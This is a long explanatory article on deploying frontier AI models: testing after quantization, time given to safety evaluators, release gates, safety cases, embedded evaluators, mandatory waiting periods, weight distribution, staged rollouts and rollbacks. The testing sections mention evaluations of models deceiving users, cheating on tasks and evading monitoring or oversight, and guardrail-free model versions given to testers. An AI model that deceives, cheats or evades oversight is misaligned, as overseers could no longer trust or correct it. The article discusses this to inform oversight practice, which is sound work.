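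A host can test whether quantization changed how often a model refuses by sending each harmful prompt to both the original and the quantized model and counting only the prompts where one complies and the other refuses. If quantization has no overall effect, about half of these prompts should change in each direction. For Llama, they split 54 to 13, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. A change on a single prompt is weak evidence of an overall shift, because even Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. If labels change on 20% of prompts, a host needs about 630 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in the overall rate.

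There is much less evidence about template errors, and Kaya used each model's default template throughout. However, Llama's shift disappeared when Kaya started the model's replies with "Sure, here is", so the opening of a reply matters, and the template controls the text immediately before it. An error like the missing marker in Kimi K2's prompts could plausibly make a model refuse more or less often, so hosts should run refusal tests through the finished server, with its own template and system prompt.

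## Testing for safety before release

Before a release, a developer's safety testers try to find out what harm the new model could do and whether its safeguards would prevent it. They do much of this testing on a near-final checkpoint, in the same days or weeks that engineers are preparing to serve the model. If the engineers finish sooner, the company may launch sooner, and the testers may lose time that nobody formally promised them.

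### What testers do with a near-final checkpoint

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the results to thresholds. If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

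A test result can therefore create new work. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails.

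Behaviour tests check whether a model deceives its user, cheats on a task or tries to get around monitoring when nobody is trying to misuse it. Testers also look for milder faults, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update in 2025. It helps if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought.

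Red-teamers test the safeguards by trying to get the model to give forbidden help. They need to test the whole service, with filters and account checks switched on, because a filter may still block a jailbreak that works on the model. This can be a large effort. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that more than 70 Microsoft experts spent several weeks attacking successive checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model.

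Outside testers repeat some of this work and add their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testers can start sooner with an early checkpoint, but further training can make their results out of date.

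Someone then has to decide whether the model is ready. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

### Machine time and human time

Developers can automate much of the testing. Software can ask a model thousands of questions, give it software tasks, replay known jailbreaks and have another model grade the replies. With enough chips, much of this takes hours. Developers can also run the same tests on checkpoints throughout training, so they find fewer surprises at the end.

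People still have to invent attacks that no test set contains, design experiments for new kinds of behaviour and interpret the results. METR, for example, ran its standard software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol but warned that the measurement depended heavily on how its staff analysed the runs.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it ran out of time. It received a first checkpoint twelve days before the launch in February 2026 and a second two days after the first, and has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to run to take significant time to develop.

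Some tests also can't be sped up with more chips or people. If a task keeps an agent busy for three days, the tester has to wait three days for the result. More of the important tests may be like this in future. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory are harder to find in short periods.

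Fixing a serious fault adds further delay. Engineers may have to train a new checkpoint, and testers then have to repeat at least the tests that the change could affect. The final review may be short, but reviewers must wait for the results and need enough time to read them.

### How long outside testers get

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release a major model. miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 search system cards and testers' own reports for statements about access, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list ends in April 2026. These entries concern METR, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks:

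| Model and release date | Tester | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
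| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most of the risks and test methods it covers. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, states that substantially novel systems often need at least that long. No evaluator in the table had 20 days. METR came closest, with about 15 business days each for o3 and GPT-5, while UK AISI had three for Claude Opus 4.6.

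Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so it may not count as substantially novel, and testers could probably reuse much of their earlier work. Both points make a short test easier to defend, though they didn't help Apollo.

Testers may also spend only part of their access period testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. If those results had been alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to fix the problem or postpone the launch.

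miclchen could list only the periods that companies or testers had disclosed, and these may not be typical. Practice may also have changed since April. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists later evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR takes no payment for this work, but it isn't entirely free to report what it finds. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about Sol because METR had seen sensitive information.

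Testing started much earlier for GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing, and The Decoder mentioned reports that its safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

Later testing periods did not get steadily shorter. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's Opus models did shrink, from about six working days for one version to three for the next.

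### Would faster serving shorten testing?

Suppose engineers freeze a checkpoint on day 0. They need S days to get it ready to serve, and testers, who start at the same time, need V days. If the company has an explicit gate, a rule that it won't launch until the tests are complete, then

release day = max(S, V)

If it has no gate and launches as soon as the servers are ready, the release day is S, and the testers get at most S days. With V at 28 days, which is four weeks or 20 working days, faster serving has the following effects:

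| | S = 21 | S = 7 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with a gate | Day 28 | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| Release without a gate | Day 21 | Day 7 | Day 0 |
| Testing before release, without a gate | 21 days | 7 days | None |

When S is 21, testers at the company without a gate get three of the four weeks they need, and only because the engineers take that long to get the model ready to serve. If the engineers can serve the model immediately, the testers have no time to test it before release.

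Faster serving may also put a company under much more pressure to drop its gate. At first the gate delays the launch by one week. When S falls to zero, it delays the launch by four weeks, and everyone in the company can see that the servers are ready.

If the tests take only 14 days, a company with a gate can move its release from day 21 to day 14 without dropping any planned test. But the testers lose a spare week they could have used to follow up an unexpected result. The company should allow time for such follow-up when it decides how long testing takes.

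#### When something else sets the date

A company may have chosen its launch date, D, for another reason, such as a rival's release. Without a gate, the model is then released on day S or day D, whichever is later. Cutting S from 21 to 0 gives the testers 21 fewer days if D is 0, seven fewer if D is 14, and no fewer if D is 21 or later. So the argument holds only if serving would otherwise delay the launch.

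That is probably uncommon for closed models. Their developers already run them during training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers and learn from their scores. A working server therefore exists before the final checkpoint, though it may not be ready for customers or partner clouds. Faster ports to vLLM or SGLang are therefore unlikely to explain the short access periods for Claude and GPT models.

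Competition is a more plausible cause, and it can affect safety requirements as well as the release date. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

The argument fits open-weight models better. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model itself, following a suggestion from vLLM, whose developers needed a fixed set of files to test. If porting took no time, Moonshot would have had one less reason to wait. The delay also gave Moonshot its last chance to fix any dangerous fault before people could download the weights.

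#### When faster work helps the testers

Outside testers of a closed model often access it through a server that the developer runs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Deployment automation could reduce testing time at some companies, but where the launch date is fixed, it can give these testers more time by getting their server ready sooner. If launch is set for day 28, for example, they have 14 days when the server is ready on day 14 and 26 days when it is ready on day 2.

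Automating the tests shortens V. If ten of the 28 days are machine time and engineers cut this to one, the tests take 19 days, and a company with a gate can release nine days earlier without skipping any tests. The other 18 days are human work and waiting, which extra chips do little to shorten.

miclchen's list can't show how much serving speed has mattered in practice, because it contains dates for testers' access and for releases, but not for when the servers were ready. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need all three for many launches, as well as the release dates that the companies originally planned. The researcher would also have to allow for how new each model was, since a minor update needs less testing and is usually easier to serve. Without such a comparison, a fall in testing time after a fall in porting time could easily be a coincidence.

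### Gates and safety cases

An explicit gate protects testing time whatever S is, provided that the company keeps to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes three stages, and a model needs a review to move from one to the next:

- During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.
- During staff use, the company tests the model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, and monitors it closely.
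- For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The review before staff use is important because a model can do harm before the public has access to it, and a test in the week before launch comes too late to prevent that harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, but warns that people inside a company might misuse a model, that the model might act against its developer's intentions, and that thieves might steal the weights.

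OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

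Reviewers of a safety case judge whether the evidence is good enough, which is a better test than whether 28 days have passed. But a company under pressure can more easily be lenient about evidence than about a waiting period, which anyone with the dates can check.

Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even if a developer publishes its safety case, outsiders can't confirm that it tested the same system it released, or that the published record of the tests is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems, for which reproducible builds let outsiders check each component by its hash. For a language model, a hash of the weights would not cover the chat template and filters, which can also change how safely the model behaves.

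Safety work sometimes determines when a model is released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company held Claude Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Better serving software wouldn't have shortened either delay. Both explanations come from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting a delay as caution, but the company presumably lost sales by waiting.

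A government can also delay a release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the US government's use of export controls to delay the deployment of Claude Fable.

### Testers inside the company

Outside testers could do more with a short access period if they already knew the company's models and tools. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outside testers work inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as a voluntary commitment that Anthropic has begun to fulfil. He also wants embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a future law on advanced AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI has made commitments, advocated similar steps across the industry.

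OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It involves four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs during staff use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
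- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including faults that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier runs and safety-case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can request redactions of non-public information.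 Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's test methods over six weeks. UK AISI had a tenth of that time with Claude Opus 4.6, but for a different purpose. Transluce's published terms do not let it delay a release, but it can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

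Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes every new model until its release. If Transluce found a serious fault in a new model, it could warn the committee but not the public before the launch.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The criticism is fair as far as the promise goes, but these assessors will see training records and internal tests that outside testers have generally lacked.

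Testers can also schedule their work independently of launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. This approach avoids the time pressure of a launch date, but a company could develop and release a new model between assessments.

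### A minimum wait

A law could also guarantee a minimum number of days for safety testing. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would have to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait at least 10 calendar days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The minimum might later rise to 90 days. If a developer filed a hash on 1 March under the 10-day minimum, staff couldn't start ordinary work with that checkpoint until 11 March, even if the servers were ready on the first day.

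Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so a developer can't file an early checkpoint and then use a later one without a new wait. Developers could keep training during the wait and file further checkpoints. annawang decided against also blocking training, partly because this would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model that had completed its waiting period. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

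Somebody would have to decide what "substantially more capable" means, possibly before the tests that would settle it have been run. The law would also have to specify whether a 4-bit quantized copy needs its own wait, because its hash differs from the original's. In Kadadekar's and Kaya's experiments, some 4-bit copies refused harmful requests less often, which is a good reason to test such a copy at least briefly. The developer could leave the checkpoint untouched during the ten-day wait, so the law would need to require particular tests or outside access as well.

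Amodei has proposed a related wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. The main purpose is to slow the cycle in which AI models help build better ones.

Waiting periods may slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied them to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the last approved model, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but the reasoning is convincing. This result has little bearing on the value of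 a wait for testing. Sixty days would be about twice the 20-working-day standard, while Anthropic's 14 days are half of it.

Another way to slow the cycle is to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such a cap as about equal to a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap can't replace a wait for testing, though, because it wouldn't guarantee testers any time with a particular checkpoint.

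AI Futures Notes warns against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. If only the release is delayed, the company can keep using the new model to build the next one, while the public and most outside researchers know only an older model.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring companies to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Millions of users would probably find faults that a small team of testers had missed. But if the model had a dangerous ability like Astra's, attackers would get it at the same time as everyone else.

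A company could reduce that danger by testing a model privately first, then allowing 90 days of public use before using it to help build its successor. This would suit closed models much better than open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can start with a few users and withdraw the model if a serious problem emerges.

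## Loading the weights, adding users in stages and rolling back

The new model has to be running on enough machines before a developer can give even a few users access. For the largest models, this means copying well over a terabyte of weights to every server, loading them onto the chips and getting the serving engine ready. Software does most of this work, but people still decide how much capacity the model gets and how quickly users move to it.

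### Copying the weights to many servers

Kimi K3's 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which makes 4.25 bits per weight. If all the weights used this format, the model would take up

2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 trillion bytes

or about 1.5 terabytes, slightly less than the published files.

A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so one copy takes about two minutes. Suppose a host wants to put the model on 64 servers, each big enough to hold all of it:

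| Method | Time until all 64 have the model |
|---|---|
| One source sends 64 copies in turn | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Every server with a full copy sends it to another | 14 minutes |
| The servers form a line and pass on 1,000 small pieces | 2 minutes 7 seconds |

With the second method, the number of full copies doubles every two minutes, so seven rounds are enough. With the third, each server forwards a piece as soon as it arrives, and the last server finishes less than eight seconds after the first.

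These times assume that the links run at their full rated speed, storage keeps up, each server can send and receive at full speed simultaneously, and nothing breaks. One slow server in the line delays every server behind it. In a post on weight transfer, vLLM (2026) warns of a similar problem with broadcasts, which need every machine to take part at the same time, so a single slow or failed machine can stall the rest.

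Reinforcement learning raises the same problem repeatedly, because the training machines have to send new weights to the servers after every training step. According to *fabric-lib* (2025), existing software could take tens to hundreds of seconds to do this for a trillion-parameter model. It gathered the weights on one training chip before sending them out, so that chip's network card limited the speed. *fabric-lib* instead computes a transfer schedule once, at the start. Each training chip then sends its share of the weights directly to the inference chips that need it, so all the network cards work at once. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a similar method for SGLang.

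*Miles v0.1* (2026) compared direct transfer with broadcasting and found that the advantage of direct transfer grew with the number of machines, not with the size of the model. Direct transfer was up to about 70% slower on a single machine, but it was already faster with two machines on each side. Most launches involve many machines, so hosts should usually benefit. However, these measurements come from machines in one cluster, and the first copy to a distant data centre will probably take longer.

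### Loading the chips

Once a server has the files, the engine has to do more than copy the weights into the chips' memory. vLLM, for example, also has to fuse some of the tables that a checkpoint stores separately.

Loading the weights can take up most of a server's starting time. In *Cloudburst*, Finn timed SGLang starting a 122-billion-weight Qwen model on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Startup took 695 seconds, including 531 to load the weights and 21 to import Python code. H Company's *Introducing Holo4* reports measurements for vLLM with four Qwen3.5 models. Downloading the weights took one minute for the 27-billion-weight model and nearly 11 minutes for the largest, with 397 billion weights. Fetching the engine's Docker image added two and a half minutes for each model. That was 18% of the smaller model's starting time, which implies a total of about 14 minutes, and less than 10% of the larger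 one's, which implies more than 25 minutes.

The simplest way to save time is to load the weights from storage that is faster than a disk. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) loaded checkpoints 3.6 to 8.2 times as fast as two standard loaders by making full use of each server's storage. It also estimated how long each server would take to start a given model, based on where copies were already stored, and used those estimates to choose a server.

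Later systems copy from a server that is already running the model. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes how SGLang does this without disturbing the running server's users. For DeepSeek-R1, the method also saves about 600 gigabytes of local storage on the new server. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) goes further for servers that only need to restart. A small background program keeps the weights in the chips' memory when the engine stops, and the new engine connects to them there. SGLang's developers published these loading times:

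| Model | Source of the weights | Loading time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Disk | About 440 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The server's main memory | About 60 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Another running server | Under 10 seconds |
| Ling-2.6-1T | Ordinary start | About 495 seconds |
| Ling-2.6-1T | Already in the chips' memory | About 0.63 seconds |

The DeepSeek figures come from the SGLang pull request that added loading from another server.

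With the background program, the time for a complete restart of the Ling model fell from 8.8 minutes to 32 seconds. Almost all of the remaining time is spent on work other than loading, so faster loading can't shorten the restart much further. The method also doesn't help when a server loads a model for the first time. *FlashBoot* (2026) addresses that case for racks of closely connected chips, and reports loading in less than a second from main memory or from another chip. It stores the weights as one continuous block and lets only one chip read over each link, so that adding servers doesn't slow down the others.

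When a host deploys a new model, the first server therefore starts slowly, but the host can make most later server starts much faster.

### Warming up

After loading the weights, an engine may still have to compile kernels for its chip, try several versions of a kernel to find the fastest, and record the sequence of kernels for a decoding step so that it can later start them all with one command. Engines do these things automatically, but the first user has to wait for any steps that are unfinished when their request arrives.

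Preparing the model to run can also fail. SGLang's *MiniMax M3*, a set-up guide for a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, warns that the first compilation can take from 30 seconds to a few minutes. If several chips share the model, their processes may all start compiling the same kernel at once, and one of them may load an unfinished version and crash. The guide recommends compiling the kernel with a single process before starting the server, so that every process can load the finished version from a cache. Operators can add this step to the start-up script if they know it is necessary.

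A server that is slow to start can also be mistaken for one that has failed. Engines often have a watchdog, a program that stops a server when it doesn't respond for too long. For GLM-5 on AMD chips, SGLang recommends setting the limit to 20 minutes to leave time for loading. With a shorter limit, the watchdog might keep stopping a healthy server before it finishes loading.

Before sending users to the server, the operator should have it answer some test requests. Databricks runs such tests continuously on its model servers. Chen, Hu and colleagues explain in *Reliable LLM Inference at Scale* that these tests check a server from the outside and automatically detect and recover from failures the server itself doesn't report.

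### Choosing settings

Engine teams publish recommended settings for each model and chip. For GLM-5 on NVIDIA's B200, SGLang's guide recommends specific kernels for attention and the experts. On AMD chips, it recommends different attention code, and speculative decoding isn't available. Operators can copy these settings, but the settings aren't tuned to each operator's traffic.

The number of conversations a server handles at once is the setting that depends most on traffic. Setting it too low leaves expensive chips idle, while setting it too high makes everyone wait. Coding agents can now search for a good value by experiment, as they did when Zhong and colleagues had them build complete servers. For one of the Qwen models, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a simulator of the expected traffic and used it to plan its load tests. The server produced more output with 20 simultaneous sessions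 than with 16, but only 64% of that output, by value, met the response-time targets, so the agent chose 16.

Automatic tuning went wrong in another run. An agent using the same model raised the number of sessions from 10 to 16 and revised the server's scheduling, and the server's score rose from 2.20 to 2.99. In the final test it scored only 0.48, because the share of output that met the targets had dropped from 76% to 17%. The agent had tuned the server on an unusually light sample of traffic. Zhong and colleagues generated 128 more samples, and about 96% of them started with more parallel work than the agent's sample. Their check took less than eight seconds on an ordinary processor.

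In the same study, five-minute tests also gave scores 42% to 70% higher than half-hour tests of the same servers, and 15-minute tests gave scores 4% to 21% higher. An operator who trusts a five-minute test on launch morning will probably put too many users on each server.

### Allotting capacity

The operator then decides how many chips to give the new model, usually by taking them from older ones. Much of this allocation is automatic for established models. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* describes SageServe, which forecasts traffic for each model and region. It moves requests between data centres from moment to moment and changes the number of machines over longer periods. In tests based on 10 million real requests, it used up to 25% fewer GPU-hours than the existing system. Chen and colleagues report that automatic scaling and load balancing cut Databricks' GPU costs by more than 80% compared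 with a fixed allocation.

A fixed allocation has to cover the busiest hour, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Forecasts are also least useful on launch day, when the new model has no past traffic. The operator can base a forecast on the older model's traffic, but a popular launch may bring many new users.

#### Sharing chips among many models

One way to find GPUs for a launch is to take them from models that few people use. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, studied GPU use at Alibaba Cloud, which hosts thousands of models. In their sample of 779 models, the least popular 94% received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs.

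An obvious solution is to let several models take turns on a GPU and switch whenever one has no requests. This works less well than one might expect. If requests arrive at random, the average number of models with at least one request in progress is

M × (1 − e^(−λT))

where M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests per second for each, and T is the time a request takes. With 100 models, a request for each every 27 seconds and about 17 seconds per request, roughly 46 models are busy at any moment. The operator would still need about one GPU for every two models.

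Aegaeon avoids this by switching models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model after a few tokens, moves the KV cache to main memory, loads the next model and later returns to the first. A model can often produce tokens faster than necessary, so users don't notice the pauses as long as tokens arrive on time. Restarting an engine can take tens of seconds, so Xiang and colleagues reused most of the running engine, kept the weights in main memory and loaded the next model while the current one was still working. About half the switches were almost instantaneous, and the rest took less than a second.

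In tests, Aegaeon served up to seven models per GPU. In a trial on Alibaba's service, it ran 47 models on 213 GPUs, down from 1,192 with separate allocations. Average GPU utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%, and the researchers saw no missed targets over 70 hours.

The trial is strong evidence for models with little traffic, but the largest model in it had 72 billion weights. A model of Kimi K3's size would take far longer to switch. Aegaeon also lost its advantage over a system without switching when the response-time targets were cut to a fifth of their normal values. *Prism* (2026) instead moves memory between models on the same GPU as demand changes. That part of Prism already runs on more than 10,000 GPUs.

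### Moving users in stages

Once the servers are ready, a staged rollout is technically simple. A router sends a small share of users, say 1%, to the new model and the rest to the old one. Software compares errors, response times and other measurements for the two groups, and raises the new model's share if it does well enough. Applications don't have to change if a separate layer does the routing. For example, InfoQ (2026) reports that Netflix's existing serving layer still handles routing and logging, whether a model runs locally or on a separate GPU service.

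The router should normally keep each conversation on one model. Switching models mid-conversation might give the user inconsistent answers, and the engine would have to process the earlier text again after each switch because one model can't use another's KV cache.

#### How many requests reveal a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of requests, at random. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the operator needs

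n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If the fault affects one request in 10,000, that comes to about 30,000 requests. The wait depends on how many users have the new model. For a service with a million requests a day:

| Share on the new model | Requests per day | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
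| 100% | 1 million | 43 minutes | 30 days |

An operator that moves from 1% to 10% after a day has only a 63% chance of having seen the more common fault and almost no chance of having seen the rarer one. The rarer fault could still be more serious, for example if it produces an answer that helps someone make a weapon while the common one produces a badly formatted table.

The calculation also underestimates the waiting times, because it assumes that somebody recognises the fault the first time it occurs. If monitoring catches only one case in ten, all the waiting times are ten times as long. A fault that looks like an ordinary failure is even harder to spot. Suppose 1% of tool calls fail with the old model and 1.01% fail with the new one, which is one extra failure in 10,000 calls. By the formula for comparing two hosts, the operator would need about 15.6 million requests to each model for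 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 1% stage, the new model would take more than four years to receive that many requests.

Faults are also spread unevenly among users. If one user in 100,000 would try to misuse the model in a particular way, a first stage with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including one. The chance is probably lower if the first users are staff or volunteers. To catch faults that appear only on busy servers, the operator should give the first 1% of users about 1% of the servers, so that those servers are as busy as they will be later.

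Small stages are worthwhile because they limit the damage while engineers work out what is wrong. If that takes a day on a service that handles a million requests daily, a fault that affects one in 10,000 requests causes about one bad answer at the 1% stage and 100 at full traffic. A staged rollout is also a good test for common faults, but for rare and severe ones the operator has to rely mainly on testing before release, when red-teamers can look for harmful answers directly instead of waiting for a user to get one.

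### What a rollback needs

If the new model is faulty, the operator can send all users back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Rerouting traffic takes moments, but it only works if the old model is still running with enough capacity.

This is expensive for a large model. When the host with 64 servers is at the 10% stage, six or seven servers run the new model and the rest still run the old one, so a rollback is easy. Once all users are on the new model, the host would need another 64 servers to keep the old one ready for all of them. Most hosts will want to use those chips for other work. The cheaper choice is to keep the old weights in the servers' main memory and accept a delay, which was about a minute for DeepSeek-R1 and would probably be longer for K3. LMSYS is aiming for less than a second when SGLang switches to a standby engine, and less than ten seconds for a cold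 restart.

The delay matters most for severe faults. If a fault ruins one in ten answers on a service that handles a million requests a day, users get about 600 bad answers during an 8.8-minute restart and fewer than 40 during a 32-second one. But a few minutes of loading is very short compared with the three weeks Anthropic took to start investigating Claude's faults, so most operators would gain more from finding faults sooner than from restarting faster.

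The operator also has to know which version to go back to. Each version needs a fixed name that covers the weights, number format, chat template, engine version and settings, because a fault can come from any of them. Two of the three Claude faults ended with a rollback of code or configuration, while the model stayed the same. If a service records only "the current model", engineers can't tell which version gave a bad answer. A general name that always points to the latest version is convenient for customers, and the operator can point it back at the old one. But if customers asked for the new version by its fixed name, the operator has to leave the faulty version running for them, return an error or give them a model they didn't ask for.

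Finally, the old model has to be able to continue conversations that started with the new one. These may contain tool calls in a notation that the old model never learned, so the service should store messages in a neutral form and apply the old model's chat template after a rollback. The old model can't use the new model's KV cache, so it has to process each of these conversations from the beginning. Moonshot reports that K3 reuses more than 90% of its input from cache in coding work, so a rollback could briefly increase the prefill work for those users about tenfold. Moving everyone back at once may overload the servers, but moving them gradually leaves some users on the faulty model for longer.

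### Faster after launch

The engine keeps changing after the model has reached all its users. AMD sped up DeepSeek-V4 a hundredfold between 24 April and 20 May 2026, but this was an extreme case because the first version was so slow.

Catching up with DeepSeek's own service had taken longer a year earlier. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and on 5 May LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described what LMSYS believed was the first open-source system to nearly match DeepSeek's reported throughput. It ran on 96 H100 chips, and each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens per second and wrote 22,300. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. A cost and a selling price aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives an idea of how much a host can gain by improving its serving engine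 after the launch.

Later gains often come from removing waste that appears only under real traffic. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang* describes an engine that could compile a new kernel for nearly every request because each conversation had a different length. SGLang's maintainers made one kernel work for all lengths. In a test with 384 simultaneous sessions, output rose by 27% and the average wait for the first token fell by 36%.

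Work on the engine can also uncover wrong answers. SemiAnalysis reports a test of SGLang in which 128 requests shared a text of 127,500 tokens and the model had to find a fact in it. Prefill and decode ran on separate machines that split the model differently, and the engine put parts of the cache in the wrong places. Only two of the 128 answers were correct at first, but all were correct after a repair. The faulty version would have scored well on a speed test, so operators should check a faster engine as carefully as a new model and introduce it in the same stages.

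## Releasing weights that cannot be recalled

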